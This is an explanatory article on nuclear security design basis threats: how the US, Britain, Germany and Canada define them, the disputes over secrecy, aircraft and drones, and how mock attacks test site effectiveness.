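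The 2026 proposal would widen the exemptions for spent fuel. Operators could choose a lighter set of rules for stores outside an operating reactor's protected area, and for stores at a closed reactor once all the fuel is in dry casks. Operators who chose the lighter rules would no longer have to protect the fuel against the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that the casks are robust and that the consequences of sabotage are much lower without a fuelled reactor nearby.

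### The Department of Energy's separate system

The US Department of Energy writes its own design basis threat for the nuclear weapons complex and its other sites. Most of these sites are run by contractors and have no NRC license. The department issues the design basis threat as an internal order and does not publish the text. It assigns each asset an asset protection level, which determines how strong the protection must be. An assembled nuclear weapon needs far more protection than an office building, even if both stand on the same site.

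The department's public rules on nuclear material are also graded more finely than the NRC's formula. The grades depend on the material's form as well as its weight, so plutonium metal ranks above the same weight of plutonium in dilute scrap, whereas the formula would treat the two alike. A finer scale should leave fewer thresholds at which a small change in stock removes a whole class of attacker from the threat a site must plan for, but applying it takes more judgement.

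The department owns the sites, writes the threat and supervises the contractors. Nobody outside the government has a formal chance to comment, whereas the NRC received 919 comments on its 2007 rule. Despite this secrecy and self-supervision, the department's version of the threat was stricter than the NRC's in at least one respect, since it included weapons that the NRC had left out.

### Britain, Germany and Canada

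In Britain the government produces the threat document from intelligence assessments, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, an independent regulator, judges operators against it. The document, formerly called the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions, is classified. Under regulations made in 2003, a nuclear site must have an approved security plan. The regulator's published *Security Assessment Principles* set out the results its inspectors look for in such a plan, but the public cannot read a list of the attackers' capabilities like the one in the American rule.

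German officials use the term *Lastannahmen*, or "load assumptions". Structural engineers use the same word for the weight a bridge must carry, so the term has an engineering sense, as "design basis" does in English. Federal and state authorities settle the assumptions with advice from the police and intelligence services, and classify the result. The published law requires protection against "disruptive acts or other interference by third parties" but does not describe those third parties.

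Canada's legal approach is closer to the American model. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates the industry, sets the threat. Amendments to the public Nuclear Security Regulations in 2006 defined the term "design basis threat" and required the most sensitive sites to design their protection to counter it. They also required licensees to carry out a threat and risk assessment of their own site at least once a year, which regularly brings local knowledge into the system. Unlike the American rule, the Canadian regulations do not list the attackers' attributes.

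| System | Who writes the threat | What the public can read | Who can read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, NRC | The NRC, after other agencies comment | Kinds of capability, without quantities | Cleared people with a need to know |
| US, Department of Energy | The department | General protection rules | Cleared officials and contractors |
| Britain | The government | How the regulator assesses security plans | Cleared officials and operators' staff |
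| Germany | Federal and state authorities | The legal duty to protect | Cleared officials and operators' staff |
| Canada | The regulator | The definition and the duty to counter the threat | Cleared officials and licensees' staff |

### The dispute over secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that an attacker who knew the figures could plan around them. The NRC cites "operational security" as its reason for withholding the number of attackers, bomb sizes and exact weapons. Publishing a list of weapons that a site need not resist would probably help an attacker more than publishing the number of attackers it must resist, because a group can easily add equipment, but each extra member makes the police more likely to notice.

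The argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether the defined threat is strong enough. Several commenters on the 2007 rule, for example, wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number who carried out the September 11, 2001 attacks, and others wanted up to two dozen. The NRC could not tell them whether its own number was higher or lower. It replied that one official report had described September 11 as four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. It told the commenters who wanted two dozen that it partly agreed, and pointed to the new wording about multiple groups, which gives no number.

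The NRC did describe how it chose the number. Its staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They compared the results with earlier analyses to look for long-term trends, and also studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on protected facilities. Federal law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security agencies took part. The description is detailed enough for a statistician to object to the method, but the public has neither the data nor the result, so outsiders cannot work out how much weight the largest attacks received. The NRC added that a design basis threat is not meant to be a worst case, since there is no limit to the attacks that people can imagine.

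Outsiders can argue in detail about provisions that are public. In June 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the proposed rule, which was published in full, would let reactor owners replace their own armed guards with local police, who have other duties and less training. The group could not have made a similar objection if the protected documents had changed, and might not have known that they had.

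Courts have the same problem, and in Germany an operator lost its licence because of it. A resident near the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant challenged the licence for its spent-fuel store, and in 2013 a state appeals court annulled it. The licensing authority had kept part of its security analysis secret, and the court concluded that it had not shown that it had properly investigated certain attacks. The court did not find the store unsafe. The Federal Administrative Court let the decision stand in 2015. In 2021, parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to confirm that assessing the threat is mainly the executive's responsibility, which narrows what a court can review. The amendment makes licences easier to defend in court, but it does not help residents find out whether the assessment was sound.

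A partial remedy is to let independent people with clearance read the figures and publish their conclusions. Congress and the public learned this way, from the GAO's 2006 audit, that the NRC's commissioners had removed two weapons without explicit criteria. Attackers learned very little from the audit because they could not tell which two. The remedy works only if someone with the authority to demand the documents chooses to do so.

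The NRC now proposes to relax the handling of Safeguards Information, but not to publish more of it. Licensees must currently store and process it on stand-alone computers. The proposal would let authorised people view it over a network if it stayed on a protected machine. In September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed January 12, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. One of the NRC's reasons is that the design basis threat focuses on "non-state actors", so the present restrictions are stricter than the threat requires. This assumes that a foreign intelligence service that obtained the information would not pass it to a group willing to attack.

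## Who must stop an attacker stronger than the design basis threat?

If a design basis threat covers only non-state actors, someone other than the facility's operator must stop foreign armed forces and intelligence services. Every government that uses a design basis threat has to set such a limit. Americans have argued since the 1960s about where the limit lies and what the government must do about threats beyond it, first over a possible attack from Cuba and later over hijacked airliners.

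### The ceiling and what the State owes

In its 2021 guide, the IAEA asks each State to choose a level of attacker capability above which the State, not the operator, is responsible for the response (para. 6.27). The operator may not have enough people, equipment or money to stop stronger attackers. Design basis threats include only attackers below that level (para. 6.28). The State has to balance cost, the effect on operations and other considerations when it sets the level, so the level is partly a policy choice.

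The ceiling applies to every attribute, not only to group size. In the invented country, the armed type is eight people with semi-automatic weapons and no explosives. A group of twelve would be above the ceiling, and so would a group of four with explosives.

The operator may still have to help the State against such groups, by protecting the site or limiting the consequences. Its fences and guards would also delay twelve attackers, though probably not for as long as they would delay eight.

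The State should cover attackers stronger than the design basis threat in its contingency plan and coordinate its response with the operator's plan. The IAEA wants police forces, armed services and other agencies that would help during an attack to have a say in writing the design basis threat. Emergency services should use the national threat assessment to prepare for a release of radiation. A change in response arrangements, such as the closure of a nearby army base, may be a reason to review the threat statement.

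The IAEA does not specify how many people the State must send or how soon they must arrive. Suppose the invented site could hold off twelve attackers for 20 minutes, but the nearest police unit able to defeat them needs 35 minutes to get there. The State could station the unit closer, pay for stronger barriers, move the material elsewhere or knowingly accept the 15-minute gap. But it won't know it has this choice unless someone compares the two times. The site's own exercises won't reveal the gap, because they use only eight mock attackers, to match the design basis threat.

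### Enemies of the United States

In the United States, the ceiling is section 50.13 of the federal regulations, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). Under it, applicants for a reactor licence do not have to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, which may be a foreign government or an "other person". Nor do they have to protect against the effects of weapons that the United States uses or deploys in its own defence.

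The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the regulation amid fears that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. It reasoned that designing a reactor to withstand every modern weapon was not practicable, and that such an attack was "a risk that is shared by the nation as a whole". A federal court upheld the regulation in 1968, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

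Section 50.13 defines the ceiling by category of attacker, but it is unclear exactly who belongs in the category. A terrorist group could count as an "other person". Nuclear companies have twice tried to use this ambiguity. In 1994, after a bomb attack on the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant, the NRC required plants to prepare for vehicle bombs. The industry argued that section 50.13 excused plants from this requirement. The NRC disagreed, because building a vehicle barrier is far more practical than defending against a missile. When the NRC revised the design basis threat again in 2007, the industry argued that making the attacker any stronger would conflict with section 50.13.

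The NRC replied that its design basis threat describes attackers' capabilities, regardless of who they are or who sent them. If a foreign government sent a small team whose numbers, skills and weapons fell within the description, the guards would have to be able to stop it, but the licensee would have no duty to stop a missile fired by the same government. A private group with a missile would also be beyond the design basis, whether or not it was considered an enemy of the United States. Nearly every case therefore depends on the attackers' capabilities, and section 50.13 matters mainly for attacks that only a military could carry out.

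### What private guards can reasonably stop

The NRC sets its working ceiling with a different test. The design basis threat is the largest adversary against which "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Guards are generally limited to weapons that civilians may own, and the NRC considers it unreasonable to specify an attacker they could defeat only with weapons they may not have. A 2005 law lets the NRC authorise heavier weapons, and the agency accepts that better equipment could justify a stronger design basis threat.

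Several commenters suspected that "reasonably" meant "affordably". That would be unlawful, because a federal court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. The NRC denied that it had considered cost, but said that cost could influence its guidance on how licensees comply. That guidance includes the adversary characteristics documents, which also specify the attackers' weapons, so the public can't tell how well the agency keeps cost out of the description of the threat.

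Other commenters asked the NRC to define where the licensee's responsibility ends and the government's begins. It answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that licensees and government bodies should instead integrate their plans. It expected guards facing a stronger attacker to keep fighting with gradually declining effectiveness. Having no fixed boundary makes sense during an attack, when nobody can count the attackers and then decide who is responsible for them. But guards and police can still agree in advance how many officers will come and how quickly. The NRC did not explain in its answer why planners should leave that open.

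The NRC cannot supply the extra forces needed to stop an attacker stronger than the design basis threat. It has no authority to demand troops or to turn private guards into federal ones. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman 2013), a University of Texas working paper, argues that in many cases the government does not provide the extra security either. It cites the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which told Congress that a police assault team might need more than an hour to arrive and engage the attackers. That could be too late to prevent theft or sabotage.

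This is one group's estimate, and conditions vary between sites. The NRC, however, cites reviews led by the Department of Homeland Security of how well local police and emergency services could respond at each plant. The NRC said the reviews had identified low-cost improvements, but it published no arrival times, so the public evidence does not show how large the gap is.

Some people wanted the government to take over plant security. The NRC estimated that this would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and might cost over $1 billion a year. It also feared confusion in an emergency if the company ran the reactor and the government ran the guards. It preferred to place National Guard or police units outside a plant when the threat rises. These are fair reasons to keep private guards, but they don't show that enough outside help would come in time.

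### The dispute over aircraft

After the September 11 attacks, studies showed that American nuclear plants had not been designed to withstand the crash of a large airliner. Hardened buildings protected many safety systems, but not all. A meltdown would still have required several failures, many of which depended on the particular plant.

In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC (PRM-73-12) to base the design basis threat on the capabilities shown on September 11, with a margin of safety, and to revise security plans and exercises to match. The group also asked for shields against aircraft. Its design, which it called "beamhenge", consisted of steel beams joined by cables and netting, standing at a distance from the important buildings. The attorneys general of seven states wrote in support. In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis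 threat and to consider twelve factors, including "the potential for water-based and air-based threats".

Most public comments on the proposed rule, about 820 in all, asked the NRC to consider beamhenge or a similar barrier. In March 2007 the agency added waterborne attacks to the design basis threat, left out air attacks and rejected the barriers. It said Congress had told it to consider air-based threats, but not to include them.

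The NRC did not require plants to shoot down an aircraft or to withstand one, and it gave separate reasons for each decision. Shooting one down takes military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, which belong to the Department of Defense. A company would also need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and a missile might harm people living nearby. The NRC relied instead on stronger cockpit doors, passenger screening, air marshals and fighter patrols.

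The NRC had ordered plants in 2002 to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. It had then commissioned engineering studies of a limited number of plants, and reported that a crash at those plants was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to harm people nearby. It also reported that staff would have time to act if a release did occur. The NRC concluded that these measures were enough without beamhenge, the proposed shield of steel beams around plants.

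The argument about military weapons is convincing for missiles but doesn't apply to beamhenge, a passive structure that a company could build without firing anything. In 1994 the NRC required vehicle barriers, another passive structure, partly because they were practical. The case against beamhenge therefore depends on the claim that plants could cope with the damage. The studies behind that claim covered only some plants, and most of the detail is secret. Taken literally, the finding also allows for a higher chance of core damage without a harmful release.

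The government tested its share of the defense only lightly. In March 2006 the NRC brought together the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and military officials for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an event without deploying anyone. The exercise confirmed that the agencies agreed on their roles, but it could not show whether a fighter jet would reach a plant in time.

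A belief in air defences can deter attackers. Kirkham and Kuperman, summarising the 9/11 Commission's report, write that al-Qaeda considered crashing a plane into a nuclear plant but wrongly believed that the surrounding airspace was restricted and that any aircraft would be shot down. This gives some support to the commenters who wanted permanent no-fly zones, a request the NRC also turned down.

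In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an airliner crash. Kirkham and Kuperman see a contradiction, because the agency treats such a crash as a credible threat to future plants but leaves it out of the design basis threat for existing ones. They suggest that industry pressure to limit costs probably explains this. The NRC described the new requirement as an extra margin of safety and still classed a crash as beyond the design basis.

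The two positions are compatible, since thickening a wall in a design is far easier than rebuilding one around a working reactor. But that is an argument about cost, and the law allows the NRC to weigh cost only for measures beyond adequate protection. The argument therefore applies only if existing plants already have adequate protection, and the secret studies are the main evidence that they do.

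Opponents took the decision to court. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian group, had already sued once because the NRC had changed the design basis threat without a public rulemaking. That case ended after the NRC agreed to hold one. The two groups then challenged the resulting rule, New York State brought its own petition, and California supported them. They claimed that leaving out air attacks was arbitrary and unlawful, and that the NRC should have studied the environmental effects of such an attack. Public Citizen also objected to the ceiling, arguing that the ability of private guards should not determine the scope of the threat.

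In July 2009 the Ninth Circuit denied the petitions, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. Under the standard it applied, judges may not replace an agency's judgement with their own and may overturn a decision only for serious faults, such as ignoring an important aspect of the problem. The court said that adequate protection does not mean absolute protection and, as Courthouse News reported, that operators need not guard against "each and every" attack. The ruling established that the NRC could lawfully leave defence against aircraft attacks to the rest of the government. It was not the court's role to decide whether the plants could survive a crash or the air force could prevent one.

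### Drones and other attacks from a distance

Drones make it harder to set the upper limit of the design basis threat, because a small group can now attack from the air without hijacking an aircraft. The IAEA asks States to consider stand-off attacks, which use devices operated from a distance, such as drones, missiles or directed-energy weapons. It lets each State decide which of these the operator must be able to defeat. An agency can include drones using the IAEA's model table, which lists "air" as a possible pathway.

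The public American rule does not mention drones, and the NRC's 2026 proposal would not add them. Licensees may still have to prepare for them, because the protected documents could arguably include a small drone among the weapons or hand-carried equipment without a change to the public text.

The reasons for leaving out airliners apply only partly to small drones. A roof, wall or net might be enough to protect equipment from a drone, which makes the problem more like a vehicle bomb than a missile. Interception is harder to assign to private guards, especially where the law reserves jamming equipment for government agencies, and a missed shot could hurt someone outside the fence. A sensible division would make the operator responsible for detecting drones and shielding equipment, and the State responsible for bringing the drones down. Section 50.13 does little to settle who is responsible,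 because it was meant to exclude attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, and a drone attack no longer has to come from one.

### Should every dangerous site face the same threat?

Kirkham and Kuperman propose a single design basis threat for every American site where an attack could be catastrophic, whether a company or the government runs it. It would cover power reactors and sites with nuclear weapons or significant quantities of weapon-usable material. The NRC could then divide the threat into a smaller part that its licensees must defeat and a larger part that government forces must cover. Together, licensees and government forces would have to be able to defeat the strongest credible non-state attacker. In 2007 the GAO had recommended a common design basis threat only for Department of Energy and NRC sites that store and process Category I material.

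The NRC already accepts a uniform threat within each class of facility. It applies the same threat to new and existing power plants, and it refused a request to write a separate one for each site. It justifies different threats for different classes by the consequences of an attack and the difficulty of carrying it out. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the NRC assumes a stronger attacker for theft than for sabotage, partly because a thief also has to get out. Kirkham and Kuperman reply that nobody can rank the consequences reliably, because stolen material might never become a working bomb.

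Some invented numbers show how hard it is to compare theft with sabotage. If a theft had a one in twenty chance of leading to a bomb that did 200 units of harm, the expected harm would be 10 units. If an act of sabotage had an even chance of causing 30 units, the expected harm would be 15, so sabotage would be worse. But if the thieves' chance of building a bomb were one in ten, the expected harm from theft would be 20 and the order would reverse. Nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of two. This uncertainty undermines the case for different levels, though it doesn't show that equal levels are right.

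The proposal is most persuasive for research reactors. The NRC does not require them to protect against either design basis threat, even if they hold Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium. It says that most hold little material, in forms that are hard to handle or disperse, and that the reactors still using highly enriched uranium are due to switch to less enriched fuel. Kirkham and Kuperman accept a weaker sabotage threat for research reactors, which could release far less radiation. They see no justification for a weaker theft threat, since stolen uranium is just as dangerous wherever it came from. The NRC's point about small quantities doesn't address their concern, which is about the reactors that hold enough for a bomb.

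The form of the material can still justify a difference in protection. In 2005 the NRC exempted the Catawba power plant from some rules for preventing theft, for four test assemblies of fuel containing plutonium. The plutonium legally counted as a formula quantity, but it made up less than 6% of the fuel by weight. Each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and thieves would have needed a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. Protecting the assemblies to the same standard as a store of plutonium metal would have cost a lot while reducing the risk very little.

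Industry representatives raise a different objection, that private companies should not have to defend against more than they reasonably can. The Texas proposal largely answers this objection, because licensees would be responsible only for the smaller part. The armed services already make a similar distinction at their own nuclear sites. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, they separate the classes of attacker that a base must defeat from those that the defence community as a whole must handle.

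Dividing responsibility for the threat between licensees and the government is a better idea than making the threat uniform across sites. Each site could keep its present design basis threat while officials specified which stronger attackers the government would be responsible for, with what forces and how soon. The government's part would need an upper limit too. The main obstacle is legal, because the NRC can set the licensee's part but cannot commit the army, the FBI or local police to the rest. Congress or the president would have to assign that part and pay for it.

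## How does a list of attributes become a tested security system?

A design basis threat describes attackers but doesn't specify walls, alarms or guards. Under performance-based rules, each operator turns it into attack scenarios, designs measures to defeat them, and must convince the regulator that the security plan would work.

American licensees must submit a plan for protecting computers and networks alongside their security and contingency plans, according to Varnado's *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (2011), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories.

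No security system stops every attempt, so the State also has to specify how effective the system must be. Suppose the invented country requires a site to defeat the attackers in its design basis threat at least 60% of the time.

### From attributes to attack scenarios

An attack scenario is an assumed series of events representing a possible attack. The IAEA asks planners to define the attackers' likely path, the time they would need to get through each barrier, and the probability that sensors or staff would detect them. All three depend on the attributes in the threat statement. The attackers' tools largely determine how long a door holds. Their knowledge of the layout affects their choice of path, and their skill at stealth affects the chance of detection. Their numbers and weapons matter most once the guards arrive.

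The scenarios should include all credible combinations of attributes. The invented site's eight armed attackers could arrive by road or rail, with or without information from an insider. If the site had four buildings worth attacking and planners considered three ways of splitting up the group, there would be 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 48 scenarios, before accounting for the time of day. The operator would probably design against the few hardest to stop and check that the same measures covered the rest.

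Some scenarios should combine a physical attack with a cyberattack. The IAEA considers a cyberattack alone very unlikely to be enough for theft, since someone still has to carry the material away. But a cyberattack could disable an alarm, slow the guards' response or corrupt the records that would show material was missing. If malware in the scenario could reach a sensor's control computer, the operator should assume a lower chance of detection at that sensor.

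For sabotage of a reactor, planners also need to know how much equipment the attackers would have to disable. American regulators use target sets for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes a target set as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the core or expose spent fuel. If a target set consisted of three pumps in separate rooms, the attackers would have to disable all three, so the guards could prevent the damage by saving any one.

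### Detection, delay and response

A physical protection system has to detect an attack, delay the attackers and stop them. Detection requires a person as well as a sensor, because someone has to decide whether the alarm is real. Delay is the time that doors, fences and distance add to the attackers' task. Response requires getting enough guards to the right place to stop the attack.

The order of sensors and barriers matters. A thick wall in front of the first sensor gives the guards no extra time, because they don't yet know that anyone is cutting through it. Detection helps only if the remaining delay is longer than the response time. If an alarm sounds when thieves have two minutes of work left, and the guards need five minutes to arrive, the guards will be three minutes late however reliable the alarm is.

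Security engineers usually summarise a site's performance against one scenario with this formula:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that enough guards arrive before the attackers finish. Neutralisation means that those guards then capture, kill or drive off the attackers. The formula separates the two because they call for different remedies. Earlier detection and stronger barriers make interruption more likely, while more guards, better weapons and better training make neutralisation more likely.

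Suppose attackers have to pass three layers of protection, each with a sensor, and the guards need five minutes to respond.

| Layer | Probability of detection | Delay remaining after detection | Can the guards arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.5 | 9 minutes | Yes |
| Building wall | 0.7 | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Store door | 0.9 | 2 minutes | No |

The guards arrive in time unless the first two sensors both miss the attackers. The chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of interruption is 0.85. If the guards win 80% of the fights they reach in time, the site's effectiveness is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. That is above the required 0.60, so the regulator could approve the design. The most reliable sensor, the one on the store door, adds nothing to this figure because it detects the attackers too late.

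Suppose a review of the threat gives the attackers better cutting tools, which get them from the building wall to the store door two minutes faster. The delay after the second sensor falls from six minutes to four, which is less than the response time. The delay after the first sensor falls from nine minutes to seven, which is still enough. Only the first sensor now counts, so the probability of interruption is 0.5 and effectiveness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The site now fails because one attribute of the threat changed, although its sensors, barriers and guards are the same as before.

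The calculation also helps the operator choose a remedy. Strengthening the barriers after the second sensor to add two minutes of delay would restore the old score, as would getting the guards there in three and a half minutes. A better sensor on the outer fence, with a 0.9 chance of detection, would raise effectiveness to 0.72, but even a perfect sensor on the store door would not raise it. If the operator hired enough guards to win every fight, effectiveness would reach only 0.50, because the guards would arrive too late half the time.

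### How far to trust the number

The example treats response time as fixed, but guards will sometimes be quicker or slower. Suppose they are equally likely to take 3.5, 5 or 6.5 minutes, which still averages five. Effectiveness would then be about 0.59 with the old tools, just below the required level, and about 0.49 with the new ones. The fixed response time made the original site look better than it was and exaggerated the effect of the new tools. A regulator who saw only the 0.68 would not know that the site could fall below the required level.

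Multiplying the chances that each sensor misses also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but heavy rain or a fault in a shared alarm computer could affect both. In the worst case, where the second sensor misses attackers only when the first has missed them, the chance that both miss would be 0.3 instead of 0.15. With the old tools and a fixed response time, effectiveness would then be 0.56, and the site would again fail. An insider or a cyberattack could cause such a joint failure deliberately, which is a good reason to include both in the scenarios.

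The probability of neutralisation is likely the hardest of these quantities to measure, because evaluators cannot test it with a real gunfight the way they can time a saw cutting through a sample of the real door.

### From effectiveness to risk

A State that wants to compare sites also needs to consider the harm that a successful attack would do. The usual formula is:

risk = probability of attack × (1 − effectiveness) × consequence

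If an attack on the example site were certain, and a successful one would do 100 units of harm, the risk would be 1 × 0.32 × 100 = 32 units with the old tools and nearly double that, 1 × 0.60 × 100 = 60 units, with the new, better ones.

Analysts often set the probability of attack to 1 because nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. Kirkham and Kuperman cite the political scientist John Mueller, who put the likelihood that a terrorist group would acquire a nuclear weapon at "very substantially less than one in a million", and Graham Allison of Harvard, who in 2008 estimated a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within a decade. The two estimates concern different events, and neither is about a raid on a particular site. But if an analyst used numbers this far apart to calculate a site's risk, the choice of expert would change the result far more than any fence or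 guard.

Setting the probability of attack to 1 changes the question to how much harm to expect if someone attacks. This suits a design basis threat, which already assumes that attackers exist and will try. A State can then compare sites by their weaknesses and the possible consequences, and an operator can't excuse a weak fence by arguing that an attack is unlikely. However, the result no longer shows how much a country should spend on nuclear security rather than, say, flood defences. This approach also treats all sites as equally likely targets, even those that attackers have never heard of.

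Attackers may also choose the weakest site, which would make the probability of attack depend on how effective each site's security is. Game theory, which studies how opponents respond to each other's choices, is meant for this kind of problem. Kirkham and Kuperman considered it as an alternative to the design basis threat, but concluded that its theoretical and practical limitations might keep it from allocating money any better.

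### Mock attacks

Because these calculations rely on many estimates, regulators also test guards in force-on-force exercises, which resemble the red-team tests that AI developers run on their own systems. The NRC has run these exercises at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). At first each plant had one about every eight years.

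Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them (47%), the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the industry responded by pressing the NRC to close the testing programme, which the NRC did that summer.

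The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it redesigned the exercises after the September 11 attacks and by late 2004 was testing each site every three years, with plants running their own exercises in the years between. Congress wrote the three-year interval into law in 2005. The U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* section requires the NRC to evaluate, at least once every three years, how well a site's private guards can defend against the design basis threat. Each evaluation must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

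In 2025, each inspection had two phases. Inspectors first toured the site, studied the guards' positions and played through attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command, to probe the weaknesses they had found. In the second phase, a mock adversary force carried out the attacks using laser equipment and simulated explosives. One guard force fought the mock attackers while another kept protecting the site.

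The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported 33 exercises during 18 inspections for 2025. Seventeen inspections were at power plants and one was at a fuel plant that handles weapon-usable material. Three more exercises were canceled, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding.

| Outcome | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved strategy effectively | 30 |
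| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but not before the attackers had disabled part of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much for inspectors to judge it | 0 |

From 2018 to 2025, zero to two exercises a year were ineffective. The NRC classed each as a finding of very low security significance, which requires no further regulatory action once the plant has corrected the problem.

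Guards have probably improved since the 1990s, but these much better results are not directly comparable with the older ones. The older figure is a count of plants rather than exercises, and the NRC has changed both the threat and the way it runs the exercises. If every site had the 0.68 effectiveness of the invented example, about 22 of the 33 exercises would have gone well, but 30 did. Either real sites are considerably more effective than that against the scenarios they faced, or those scenarios were easier than the full threat.

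The figures are less informative about any single site. A site whose true effectiveness had fallen to 0.40 would still pass one exercise 40% of the time and two in a row 16% of the time, so a second exercise makes inspectors much more likely to notice a weak site.

### What changed in 2026

On January 1, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nonetheless cut the number of exercises it runs at each power plant from two to one in every three-year cycle, and began observing one of the plant's own exercises more closely. In February, its staff asked to return to two. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff's proposal, explains that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack.

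The commissioners refused in April, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and went further than the staff had asked. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how the transition will work, including how plants will manage without the laser equipment and mock attackers that the NRC now provides. It is still unclear who will play the adversary.

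In the meantime, plants may write their own scenarios. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will choose the target sets, the lines of attack and the attributes of the attackers, and it must approve the finished scenarios. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that licensees know their facilities better than the NRC does, so their involvement would make the exercises more realistic. The NRC argues in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that the new security inspections will meet the same goals with about half the resources.

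A plant's own staff may know about a weakness that visiting inspectors would miss, but they also have a reason to leave it out of the scenario. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that they would create conflicts of interest that violate the mandate from Congress. The U.S. Code requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations but doesn't state who must run the exercises within them, so it is unclear whether the change would violate the mandate. The concern that staff might leave out known weaknesses is stronger. The NRC can reject a weak scenario until 2028, but its decision to become an observer doesn't specify whether it will keep that power afterward.

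The commissioners also dropped the labels "effective" and "ineffective". The staff had argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and led to disputes over scenarios. An ineffective exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself, although plants must still correct the weaknesses it reveals. Guards may well learn more without the labels, but the public will learn less. The staff expect the annual report to Congress to stop giving formal outcomes, so the 2025 figures may be among the last. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but a decline will be harder to see without a consistent score.

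### A weaker attacker in the exercise?

The nuclear industry is also developing a scoring method that would limit how many attributes of the design basis threat the mock attackers can use in one exercise scenario. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, who will evaluate the method, say it would keep scenarios realistic and "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The Department of Energy already uses a similar method.

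The argument for realism is fair. The American rule covers insiders, cyberattacks, and vehicle bombs on land and water, and a raid that used everything at once would resemble the implausible composite adversary the IAEA warns against. The argument about private guards is less convincing, because the commissioners already consider what such guards can reasonably stop when they set the threat. Applying the same test to the exercise would weaken the attacker twice for the same reason. Limiting an exercise to attributes that plausibly occur together would avoid this problem, but limiting their total number might not.

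Under the second change, exercises will no longer test certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary. Inspectors will assess these tactics in other ways. The staff acknowledge that both changes could give the impression that exercises do not test the whole design basis threat, an impression that would be accurate for the dropped tactics.

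In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones, and estimated that its package of changes would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. A regulator that prescribes fewer measures has a greater need for tests that show whether operators' own choices work, but the NRC is also cutting back its own tests.

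### What a mock attack can't test

Unlike a real attack, even a well-designed exercise comes with advance notice, because the plant has to arrange for two guard forces to be on site. In the 1990s, according to Lyman, owners strengthened their security before the tests. Advance notice makes a good result weaker evidence of security and a bad result more worrying. The 27 failures by 1998 happened even though the plants had prepared.

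Safety rules cause other distortions. Nobody fires live ammunition or blows up a door, and organisers sometimes have to call a time-out. Guards and attackers may also take risks against lasers that they would not take against bullets. These effects could favour either side, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

Insiders are probably the largest gap in what exercises can test. An exercise can give the attackers inside information or have an employee open a door, but it can't show whether a real employee would accept a bribe or reproduce a theft that takes months. Suppose an insider needs 12 trips to carry out enough material, and the exit check has a 20% chance of detecting each one. The chance of catching the thief over all 12 trips is 1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93, but it is only 0.74 over the first six. The delay in this scenario is the number of trips still to come, which a mock attack lasting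 a few hours can't measure.

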